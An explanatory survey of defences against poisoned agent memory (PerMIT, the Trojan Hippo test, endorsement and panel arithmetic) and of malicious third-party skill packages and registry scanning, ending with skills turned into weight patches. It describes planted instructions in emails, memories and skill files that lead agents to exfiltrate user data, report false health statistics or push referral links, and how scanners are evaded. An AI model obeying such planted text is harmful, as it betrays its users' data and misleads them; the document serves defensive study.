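Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the proofs of both single-user theorems, but not those for the community version. Even a verified proof applies only to a mathematical model of the software, and the software itself may differ. Jiang and colleagues found such a difference in another defence, "provable policy", which is supposed to stop an agent from sending email after it has read untrusted content. With one language model, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups. One part of the program recorded that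 the agent had read untrusted email, but the part that controlled sending never received the update.

In PerMIT, "trusted" means authorized, not necessarily true. The gate would display the false download address from the documentation page described earlier, along with its source, and a reviewer who believed the page would accept it. The agent would then download from the attacker, even though Action Integrity held.

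An approval also covers one value for one tool, not the whole action. A user might approve a colleague's address for one email and a confidential paragraph for another. The agent could later send the paragraph to the colleague without a further check. TMA-NM, a similar system Louck published in 2026, prevents this by requiring a new approval for each concrete action, but users then can't reuse approvals.

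The same limit affects attacks that spread a falsehood over several plausible notes. The protected model can't combine the notes while they remain behind handles, but each note might pass the gate on its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a person or agent could review related memories together, but they have not tested this.

### The Trojan Hippo test

Trojan Hippo, a test that Das and others published in 2026, simulates an email assistant. A hostile email leaves harmful text in the assistant's memory. Several sessions later, the user raises a sensitive subject such as health or tax. The attack succeeds if the assistant then sends the user's information to the attacker. Each memory set-up has 20 test cases, so one successful attack adds five percentage points to the attack success rate.

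The first three results columns below are for an ordinary memory that searches stored passages. The auditor in the third column is a language model that judges each retrieved entry separately.

| Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | Auditor | PerMIT, gate accepts everything | PerMIT, model reviews its own requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
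| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attacks on PerMIT succeeded, either, when one of two small Qwen models reviewed the requests or when the researchers repeated the test with three more protected models. But even when the gate accepted everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so for Kimi K2.5 most of the improvement came from the rest of the system. The test is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers can recognize harmful content. With 20 cases, a result of zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

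A-MemGuard made little difference here, while the simpler auditor performed nearly as well as PerMIT. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own versions of both defences, so the originals might perform differently.

PerMIT's effect on usefulness varied by model. The main measure is a harmonic mean of scores for seven abilities, which falls to zero if any one score does. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 54 with the undefended memory to 89 with PerMIT and self-review. For GPT-5.4, the same change lowered it from 99 to 79, though it was 91 with the auditor. These comparisons are between whole systems, and PerMIT's reader also uses a different search method, so the differences may not be due to the defences alone. Reviewers also blocked some harmless content. Models reviewing their own requests rejected 3% to 14% of it, and the small Qwen models rejected 5% to 34%.

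### Counting endorsements

In a community, PerMIT reuses the decisions that people and agents make at their own gates. Each signed decision goes into a shared log and applies to one exact piece of content and one use, so an acceptance also serves as an endorsement. Each identity can endorse an entry once. When an entry has N endorsements for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users who retrieve it from the shared store can use it with that tool without a gate. Entries that only inform the agent's reasoning collect endorsements too, but those endorsements do not authorize any sensitive tool.

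How much protection N endorsements give depends on how reviewers make mistakes. The following simplified example is the author's own and does not come from the PerMIT paper. Suppose that promotion needs five endorsements, that an attacker controls two identities, and that a single rejection blocks an entry. A false entry then needs three honest reviewers to accept it. If each wrongly accepts 5% of false entries, and their errors are independent, the chance is

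0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

If three reviewers each miss 5% of false entries and their errors are independent, all three will approve a given false entry with a probability of 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If they all run the same model and err on the same entries, the chance is 5%. Even a little shared error raises the chance substantially. If the reviewers make identical judgments on a tenth of false entries and independent ones on the rest, the chance is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.0125%, or about 0.5%, which is 41 times the independent figure.

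The example also shows why rejections have to count. If they had no effect, the attacker could keep showing the entry to more reviewers until three accepted it. With 100 honest, independent reviewers, the chance that at least three would accept it is 88%.

### Disputes and panels

In PerMIT, one valid rejection freezes an entry's promotion. People who confirm the entry themselves can still use it, with a warning. But an attacker could reject useful entries to keep them out of the shared pool, so a panel decides what happens next. The panel consists of the next users who need the entry, have not judged it before and meet certain identity conditions. In the main setting, the first 31 eligible decisions count. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it from the pool, so 31 decisions always produce exactly one of these results. A cleared entry still needs its N endorsements.

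Jiang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry becomes community-confirmed in one attempt. Let q be the lowest chance that an honest reviewer catches it, f the number of identities the attacker controls, and f_s the number of those that can sit on a panel. For a panel of k members that needs m acceptances,

P(promotion) ≤ (1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − f_s of k − f_s honest members accept)

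The first term covers promotion without a dispute, and the second covers a panel that wrongly clears the entry. With q = 0.6, N = 10, f = 2 and f_s = 1, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, and the second is 0.83%. The limit is their sum, about 0.9%. Requiring more endorsements would hardly lower it, because that reduces only the first term. Better reviewers would lower it much more, and worse ones would raise it sharply, to about 10% if q falls to 0.5.

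None of the attack strategies that the researchers tried exceeded the limit in five billion simulated attempts. But the researchers chose how accurate the simulated reviewers were, so the simulation tests the protocol's arithmetic, not whether real reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries. In a separate simulation of 120 users and 122 entries, sharing endorsements saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%.

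### Communities of agents on τ²-bench

The researchers also had communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build shared knowledge without human help. The agents worked on telecom problems from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They saved what they learned and reviewed each other's entries, with N = 10. The researchers then submitted 12 entries containing direct attacks on memory, and none became community-confirmed.

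That result is encouraging, but no promotions in 12 attempts is compatible with a true promotion rate of up to about 22%, and the researchers did not adapt the attacks to the reviewers. They also measured only promotion, so they would have missed cases where an agent accepted a harmful entry for its own use. The smallest community could not have cleared any disputed entry, because clearing one takes 20 acceptances.

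To test whether the knowledge was useful, the researchers gave it to new agents that attempted each of 24 other telecom tasks twice. The table gives average completion scores with knowledge from communities of 90. The expert manual is a set of instructions that people wrote, and the unfiltered knowledge had not gone through community promotion.

| Model | No shared knowledge | Expert manual | Unfiltered shared knowledge | PerMIT |
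|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% | 96.9% |

Across all four community sizes, PerMIT's knowledge raised scores by 13.6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.2 for Kimi K2.5. Both gains were statistically significant. GLM-5 gained only 0.5 points, which could be chance, but it had little room to improve. Most of the gains came from tasks that involved fixing problems with picture messages.

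All three models did better with unfiltered knowledge than with PerMIT's filtered knowledge. The comparison is only descriptive, since the collections differed in size and content, and it involved no attacks. Still, it suggests that filtering can reduce performance. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 community had 71 entries available without the filter and 48 with it.

Larger communities built larger collections, with 3 to 7 entries for 12 agents and 45 to 64 for 90. Reviews per agent stayed about the same or fell between 24 and 90 agents. Scores did not rise steadily with community size, and Kimi K2.5 scored highest in the smallest community.

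In banking tasks, shared knowledge made no detectable difference for any of the three models. Jiang and colleagues explain that agents could already look up most of what they needed in the bank's documents, whereas the telecom tasks required experience that no document contained. If they are right, a pool should mainly store what agents can learn only by trying.

### Fake identities

An attacker who can create enough identities can supply all the endorsements. PerMIT therefore requires N to be larger than the number of identities the attacker will ever control, including any that build up a good reputation first. This means somebody must verify identities or make them hard to create. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that where anyone can create identities freely, an attacker can control any number of them and the community guarantees do not apply. A public site with free accounts would be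 in that position. The size of the margin also matters. With N = 10 and eight hostile identities, the first term of the limit rises from 0.07% to 16%.

Attackers can also reword a rejected entry and submit it again as new content. At a 0.9% success rate per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. PerMIT limits how many entries each identity can submit in a given period, which slows attackers only if identities are scarce.

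### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The formula for the limit assumes that each honest reviewer has a chance of at least q of catching the entry, even after all earlier reviewers have missed it. The reviewers' errors need not be independent. But if the reviewers share a weakness, their chance of catching an entry that others missed may be far below their average accuracy, and an operator who used average accuracy as q could greatly overestimate the protection.

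Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users, limiting how many endorsements can come from one group, and periodically showing promoted entries to people who have not judged them. In each run of their own telecom experiment, however, a single model family both wrote and reviewed the entries, the arrangement most exposed to shared errors. They also concede that the community tier offers no protection against a falsehood that no honest reviewer can recognize.

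### Careless approval

PerMIT reduces many possible attacks to one decision, so it depends heavily on how carefully users make that decision. If a user carelessly approves a false summary, the protected model can read it and be misled. The model can then pass the approved text, without another check, to tools that only fetch data, such as a web search. A stricter setting extends the checks to those tools.

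According to the paper, the damage from a mistaken approval is limited and traceable. Sensitive tools still accept only values that the user typed or approved, and the log records which approval let the text in. In a community, other reviewers may catch the mistake, and anyone who publishes an entry that a panel later removes temporarily loses the right to submit.

They have not measured how carefully people would review requests. In the tests of ordinary, harmless tasks, the gate opened about once per task, and people who see mostly harmless requests may stop reading them. The design is especially weak when it asks for approval of many items at once, because people may not read them all even when every item is displayed in full.

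### Entries that go stale

A note can still have honest endorsements after it has become outdated. PerMIT retires entries that nobody has needed for a set time. It also suspends a promoted entry after a valid rejection. Until a panel decides, anyone without a personal approval must confirm the entry again.

The first rule depends on demand, not age, so it would keep a popular but outdated note. The second rule needs someone to reject the note, which is less likely after promotion because most users no longer see the gate. Periodic review by people who haven't judged the note before would help, provided they know what has changed.

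*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes HiCoMER, a system that tracks conflicts between memories as a team's decisions change. Its search prioritizes memories that are still valid over those that merely resemble the question. Endorsement counts don't show whether a memory is still valid, so a pool would need to record that separately, for example by marking that one note replaces another.

After the pool removes an outdated entry, users who personally approved it keep their trusted copies, and their agents can still use them without a gate. PerMIT allows this so that nobody can delete another person's memories by disputing them. PerMIT describes expiring approvals as a possible extension but does not yet specify them in full.

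## Third-party skill packages and their registries

PerMIT keeps outside text away from the model that plans an agent's work. That approach doesn't suit skill packages, because a skill helps only if the agent reads and follows its instructions. Anyone who installs a stranger's skill therefore lets the stranger direct the agent, and often run programs through it.

### What a package contains and how an agent loads it

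Many skills follow an open format that appeared in late 2025 and that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, specified. A package for filling in a tax form, to take an invented example, might contain four files:

- `SKILL.md` has the skill's name, a description of the tasks it suits, and instructions in plain language.
- `scripts/fill_form.py` is a program that writes figures into the form.
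- `references/deductions.md` has detailed notes on expenses.
- `assets/form.pdf` is the blank form.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same layout, in which only the instruction file is required. A package can even include a trained model, which nobody can check by reading it.

The agent first uses the name and description to decide whether the skill fits a task. When a user asks for help with a tax return, the agent copies `SKILL.md` into its context, next to the user's request. The instructions may tell it to open `deductions.md` if the user is self-employed, which adds that file to the context too. To fill in the form, the agent runs the script from its command line. The script has the same permissions as the agent. Unless someone has restricted them, it can typically read the user's files, use saved passwords and connect to the internet.

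Many packages have no scripts. For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three registries: ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. At least one script was included in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, compared with only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from the other sources. A scanner that examined only program files would have nothing to check in most of these packages.

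### How a sentence can do the work of malware

Ordinary malware needs code that finds valuable files and sends them to an attacker. An agent already has tools that read files and send messages, so an attacker may need only a sentence telling it to use them. The computer's usual access controls offer little protection, because the user started the agent and gave it permission to do both.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. The analysis classed 6,637 as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in their documentation. One skill for writing sales emails included an instruction to send a copy of every message, along with the user's research, to an outside address. Another, for looking up World Health Organization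 statistics, included an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero. The second skill steals nothing and damages no files, so a conventional antivirus program would have little to detect.

Plain instructions can also make money for a skill's publisher. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill that offered advice on banks, brokers and currency exchanges. The skill contained a list of about 60 products with referral links and instructions for the agent to always use those links. Users who asked for advice received what looked like an expert recommendation, and the publisher could change the list at any time.

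In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) call such instructions "natural language malware" and note that writing them takes little technical knowledge. Yet all 76 confirmed malicious skills in their sample contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Their sample dates from early February, during a large malware campaign, while VirusTotal's is much larger and more recent. That may explain some of the difference, though the two teams may also have defined malicious code differently.

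Malicious instructions are harder to spot in a skill than in a shared memory. A memory entry should contain information, so a command in it is suspicious. But a skill is mostly commands, and a reviewer has to judge whether each one serves the skill's stated purpose. In the tax example, an instruction to send the completed form to the tax office would be normal, but the same instruction with a different address could be theft.

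### ClawHavoc and ClawHub's response

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its skill registry. In early 2026, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, according to The Hacker News. Of these, 335 belonged to a campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills came with instructions to install another program, which was supposedly needed for the skill to work. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency and is available to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month.

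The attackers chose disguises that would attract people with something to steal. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools and 34 that posed as trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 used misspellings of ClawHub's name. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* gives a separate count of 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January and 386 more from 31 January to 2 February.

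Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub first responded by letting signed-in users report skills and automatically hiding any skill that more than three users had reported. This could limit the damage only after people noticed a problem. It also let four accounts hide a rival's honest skill. The same weakness led PerMIT's designers to add panels for disputed entries.

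The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub then began scanning every published skill. ClawHub looks up each skill's SHA-256 hash in VirusTotal's database and, if there is no match, submits the package for analysis. It automatically approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning was not a complete solution.

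Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them installed password-stealing programs on Macs, and their instructions closely resembled those in ClawHavoc. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and in June it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. The five are only the cases that one team found, in a registry that listed 18,412 skills in March. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a much larger total from the security company Acronis, but that total doesn't show how many of the skills were still available.

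### The skills.sh campaign

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack that took place on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July, the attacker created a GitHub organization with a name resembling that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's code and skills into it. Three days later, the copied skills started getting installs on skills.sh, while their files were still harmless.

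On 11 July, the attacker changed the skills so that an agent following their setup instructions would run a program that stole passwords and access keys. That same day, the skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. That figure adds up the install counts for each skill, so one person who installed six of them on three computers could have added 18. It also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skill files were still clean. Nobody knows how many people the program affected. Zenity says only that it saw the program collecting passwords and keys when it ran the skills in a test environment.

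The same attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other people identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, whereas the malicious skills lasted 22 days. Two packages are too few for a general comparison, but PyPI is much older than the skill registries, and security researchers watch it closely. Skill registries may need years to attract similar attention.

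Install counts did not protect users here and may have made them more likely to trust the skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also saw malicious skills reach high download counts before a registry removed them, and warn that publishers can inflate these counts.

### Why estimates of the malicious share disagree

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from well under 1% to nearly half, partly because they count different things. A skill is flagged if a scanner has raised an alert about it. It is vulnerable if it has a weakness an attacker could use, such as careless handling of passwords, even if its maker meant no harm. It is confirmed malicious if a person or a test run has shown that it was designed to cause harm.

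Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk, a company that sells security software, found a large gap between these categories. They scanned 3,984 skills and flagged 534 (13.4%) for at least one critical issue. They confirmed by hand that 76 skills, 1.9% of the sample, were malicious. The true number could be higher, since they didn't have time to review every flagged skill. They also counted copies that attackers republished under new names as separate skills, and one attacker had produced more than 40 such copies.

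Many more skills were vulnerable but not malicious. On ClawHub, 17.7% of skills fetched content from outside sources that an attacker might be able to alter, and 7.1% handled passwords or access keys unsafely. A skill that summarizes web pages has to fetch outside content, so fetching alone shouldn't count as malicious.

The share of skills found to be malicious also depends on where and when researchers look. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* reports malicious behaviour in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills the security company analysed in the first week of February, during the ClawHavoc campaign. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that ESET, another security company, expanded its scans from 60,000 skills in March to almost 900,000 in May. The number of malicious skills it found rose from about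 600 to over 3,000, but their share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%.

| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security (vendor) | 2,857 on ClawHub | Judged malicious | 341, or 11.9% |
| Bitdefender (vendor) | OpenClaw skills, first week of February | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | Flagged for a critical issue | 534, or 13.4% |
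| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | The same collection | Confirmed malicious by hand | 76, or 1.9% |
| ESET (vendor), in Help Net Security | Almost 900,000 by May | Judged malicious | Over 3,000, or about 0.3% |
| VirusTotal (vendor) | 35,878 submitted for scanning | Judged malicious | 6,637, or 18.5% |
| Registries' own scans, in Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory | Flagged | 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% |
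| Holzbauer and colleagues (universities) | 2,887 flagged cases | Still suspicious after a check of the surrounding project | 15, or 0.52% |

VirusTotal's share may be high because people are more likely to submit a file when they suspect it. The vendors in the table sell or provide protection against malicious software, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers. Their evidence can still be good. Snyk, for example, published its categories and named several of the malicious skills, so others can check some of its claims.

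Different scanners often flag different skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but for 72% of those, only one did. All five agreed on just 33. A registry could therefore report a rate of 31% or 0.12% for the same skills, depending on whether it requires one scanner or all five to flag a skill. *ClawHub Security Signals (2026)* has since assembled scanner results for 67,453 skill versions to study such disagreements, and does not estimate how many skills are malicious.

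Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alerts came from examining skills in isolation. For example, a skill that restarts servers might look dangerous on its own but normal in a project for managing servers. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, they had a language model compare the skill with the documentation and code around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Two human reviewers also examined 18 of the flagged projects and considered them all benign.

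The 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place. It could also be too low, because the model was given only short extracts from each project. A malicious skill in a copy of a legitimate project, as in the skills.sh campaign, might appear to fit its surroundings. The human check found no malicious projects among 18, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The study is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't establish how many skills are malicious.

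### How the scanning methods compare

Static scanning searches a package's files for suspicious patterns, such as known malicious addresses or commands that read password files. It is fast and doesn't run the package's code. But it may flag a legitimate server-management skill that contains the same commands as a malicious one, and it may miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary words.

A language model can analyze the meaning of a skill's instructions. VirusTotal (2026) describes using Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this in its review tool, Code Insight. The model reads `SKILL.md`, then the scripts and other files referenced there, and summarizes what the skill would do, regardless of how the skill is described. This can catch a request to send private data to an unrelated address, but the verdict is still a prediction because nobody has run the skill.

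SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built, has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and records what happens. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching anything valuable. If anything tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing an access key, the sandbox returns a marker instead of the real contents. SkillDetonate follows the marker through files, programs, network connections and the agent's own context. It raises an alarm if the marker goes to an unapproved address, or if the skill changes files outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

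Following the marker greatly reduces false alarms, because many harmless skills both read an access key and connect to the internet. Without this feature, SkillDetonate caught almost as many attacks, but it wrongly flagged 16% of harmless skills instead of 2%.

Attackers and researchers have evaded scanners, and content that a skill links to can change after a review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a harmless test by the security company AIR that showed this. Ji and colleagues therefore tested each method on real malicious skills, both unaltered and disguised. Each of the last three columns below gives either a result for the unaltered and disguised versions combined or the time a check took.

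| Method | Unaltered malicious skills caught | All versions caught | Harmless skills flagged, all versions | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules (Cisco's scanner) | 98.6% | 39.4% | 11.3% | 21 seconds |
| Language model asked whether the skill is malicious | 84.1% | 73.4% | 14.0% | 38 seconds |
| SkillDetonate | 87.6% | 87.3% | 2.0% | 153 seconds |

The static scanner caught the most attacks in unaltered skills, so static scanning, which takes little compute, is worthwhile against attackers who don't try to evade it. SkillDetonate did much better than the scanner once the researchers included disguised versions. It caught 97% of a separate set of synthetic attacks, compared with 87% of the real ones.

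Most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed went undetected because the agent in the sandbox read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so it did nothing harmful. A different agent, or the same one in another run, might follow it. In other cases, the skill needed an account or a server that the sandbox lacked, or the test ran longer than the 15-minute limit.

The 87% detection rate also excludes skills that the researchers couldn't test. They started with 703 real malicious skills and kept the 622 whose harmful effects they could reproduce on Linux. If SkillDetonate missed all the other 81, its rate would be about 77%. The exclusion matters for attacks such as ClawHavoc, whose main program ran on Macs.

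Registries can save time by running only the skills that a static scanner has flagged, but they then learn little about the rest. *Beyond Maliciousness (2026)* ran every skill in its sample, whereas an earlier study it describes collected 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that looked suspicious. Running every skill in a whole registry takes considerable computing power. At 153 seconds each, the 238,180 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected would take one sandbox about 14 months, or a hundred sandboxes just over four days.

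### What a good scanner would find in 10,000 skills

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that a registry has 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious, about the share that ESET found in March. The registry then has 100 malicious skills and 9,900 harmless ones. At SkillDetonate's rates of 87% detection and 2% false alarms, the results would be:

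| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 285 | 9,715 | 10,000 |

Only 87 of the 285 flagged skills, or 31%, are malicious. If π is the share of malicious skills, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the same scanner, a flagged skill has an 83% chance of being malicious if 10% of all skills are malicious, but only a 12% chance if 0.3% are. A registry can therefore rely on the scanner's alarms much more during an attack than in quieter times.

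Scanning is still useful in the 1% example. It reduces the share of malicious skills from one in 100 before the scan to about one in 750 among those that pass. It also leaves the registry with only 285 skills to examine more closely, which would take a reviewer 95 hours at 20 minutes each. Checking all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours.

The false-alarm rate is the least certain number in the example. Ji and colleagues measured it on 150 harmless test items, of which SkillDetonate flagged three (2%). With so few flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, which would mean about 40 to 600 false alarms in the example. The estimate is even less certain because the items were variants of a smaller set of skills.

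Skills in a real registry may also be harder to classify correctly than those in a test. Cisco's scanner flagged 2% of the unaltered harmless skills that Ji and colleagues used, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that it flagged 14% of skills on skills.sh. Few of those flagged skills are likely to be malicious. If SkillDetonate's false-alarm rate also rose to 14%, it would raise 1,386 false alarms in the example, and only 6% of its alarms would be correct.

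### Limiting permissions

Users can reduce the damage from skills that scanners miss by restricting what the agent can do. The tax skill needs to read one folder and write one file, and it doesn't need the internet. If the agent runs in a sandbox with only those permissions, it can't send the user's passwords anywhere, even if the skill contains instructions to do so.

These limits have to apply to the whole agent because, as Unit 42 points out, a skill runs with all of the agent's permissions. If a user installs the tax skill in an agent that also handles email, the skill can send email too. It is safer to run an unfamiliar skill in a separate agent that has only the permissions the skill needs.

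Agents often keep lasting memories and standing instructions in ordinary text files. VirusTotal recommends preventing skills from changing these files without the user's explicit approval. Unit 42 advises comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation, since an undocumented connection may be a sign of theft.

Permission limits can't prevent a skill from misusing access it needs. A skill for sales emails must be able to send email, so its user would also have to restrict or check the recipients. The skill that reported false malaria figures needed no special permissions, and only someone who compared its answers with the original data would have noticed the error.

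### Keeping to a checked version

Pinning a version means installing exactly the files that a scan or review covered and refusing any update until someone has checked it. The skills.sh audit page for *virustotal-automation (2026)* gives the date of the check and an identifier for the exact version that passed, which helps users pin it. Ji and colleagues suggest that software should also record a skill's hash when it is scanned and compare it before every run. They note that this would break skills that update themselves.

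In the skills.sh campaign, pinning would have kept the attacker's changes from users who had installed the clean skill files before 11 July, but it would not have helped anyone who first installed the skills after that date. Pinned skills also miss corrections, so their users need to check for updates from time to time.

Registries can make pinning more reliable by storing their own copies of skills. ClawHub does this, but skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download skills from their makers' GitHub repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on these two registries that depended on seven repositories whose addresses an outsider could have taken over. Most of those on skills.sh had few users, though one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the addresses to protect users, and recommended that registries distribute fixed copies and check publishers' identities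 more strictly. A publisher's signature could then show who had released each version.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise skill developers to put everything a skill needs in its package and leave updates to the registry. Reviewers can then examine the complete skill, and a hash covers all of it.

### Removing copies already installed

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills.sh family had to delete it themselves, because removing a skill from a registry leaves installed copies in place. Zenity adds that copies of the instructions may survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. To find every copy, an organization needs a record of which skills each agent has and their exact versions.

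Deleting a skill's folder may not undo everything the skill did. VirusTotal warns that some skills write entries into an agent's memory or configuration files, which can influence the agent after the skill is gone. Unit 42 reports that some early skills on ClawHub also set up scheduled tasks that kept running after the skills were removed. Cleaning up after a skill therefore also requires checking the agent's memory, its configuration files and the computer's scheduled tasks.

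Removal also can't recover stolen passwords or keys. Zenity Labs recommends treating both the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If users can't rule that out, they should replace every password and access key the agent could have reached.

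## Turning documents and skills into weight patches

When a skill package is stored as text, the model behind an agent processes it again at each step of a task, and smaller models often follow long instructions badly. Researchers have therefore begun to convert skills and documents into weight patches, which take up no room in the prompt. Reviewers cannot read a weight patch as they can text, so they must catch anything harmful before the conversion or look for it afterwards in the model's behaviour.

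A developer can turn a text into a weight patch by training an adapter on questions and answers about the text, by training an adapter to imitate a model that has the text in its prompt, or by having a hypernetwork generate the patch.

### Training on questions and answers

Training an adapter on a document's own words is a poor way to store the document in it. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, trained adapters on individual stories and patient records. Without the document in the prompt, a model trained on the raw text answered questions about it hardly better than the unmodified model. Adapters did much better when trained on questions and answers that a language model had written about each passage.

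Let θ be the base model's weights, which stay fixed, and Δ the patch. Training searches for the Δ that makes this loss as small as possible:

L(Δ) = −Σ_t m_t log p_{θ+Δ}(x_t | x_{<t})

Here x is a question followed by its answer, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the patched model assigns to x_t given the earlier tokens. The mask m_t is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for question tokens, so only answer tokens contribute to the loss. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11.

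The training prompt leaves out the document, which improves the adapters' scores. Zuo and colleagues found that adapters trained without the document scored 19 to 26 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those trained with it scored 11 to 13. This is probably because a model given the document can copy the answer without storing anything in the patch.

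Without the document in the prompt, the better adapters scored about 13 points higher than the base model on stories and 15 to 21 points higher on patient records. When the prompt included the full document, they helped little and sometimes lowered scores.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, found the same pattern with 15 recent machine-learning papers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.2 out of 10 on questions about a paper after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on 40 question-and-answer pairs, and 6.8 when the training data also included the text, summaries and rewritten versions. Pairs written by GPT-4.1 produced better adapters than pairs written by the small base model. A document adapter therefore contains the question-writing model's interpretation of the document, including that model's mistakes, and someone who downloads the adapter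 usually doesn't see the questions or answers.

### Imitating a model that has the text in its prompt

Questions and answers suit facts, whereas a skill is meant to change how an agent works. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, therefore trained adapters on behaviour. A language model reads the complete `SKILL.md` and invents tasks that call for the skill. With the skill still in its prompt, the model then writes a response y to each task x. The adapter for skill s learns to produce the same response from the task alone:

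L(Δ_s) = −Σ_t log p_{θ+Δ_s}(y_t | x, y_{<t})

This is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another (the teacher). Here, only the teacher has the skill in its prompt. The responses are short written plans with snippets of code, which nobody runs or tests before training. The chosen setting used 64 responses per skill, and each adapter takes up about 24 MB.

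Zhang and Qi tested 21 skills on 210 software tasks with Qwen3.6-27B as the base model. The model solved 59 tasks with no skill, 54 with the skill text in its prompt and 65 with the adapters. If the three results are treated as separate samples of 210 tasks, the adapters' leads of 6 and 11 tasks could easily be due to chance. The skills were also a selected group, since an earlier benchmark had found that each either helped or made no difference.

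A control experiment also raises doubt about how much of the adapters' benefit is specific to each skill. On a subset of the tasks, the model had a success rate of 46.7% with the right skill's adapter and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill. Even this mismatched adapter did no worse than putting the right skill's text in the prompt. So the adapters do carry something specific to each skill, but part of their benefit may come from a general effect of the training or from the shorter prompt.

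### Generating a patch in one pass

Both methods above require new training for each text. A hypernetwork moves that work to the start. If G is the hypernetwork, φ its own weights and s a text, the patch is G_φ(s), and training minimizes

L(φ) = −Σ log p_{θ+G_φ(s)}(y | x)

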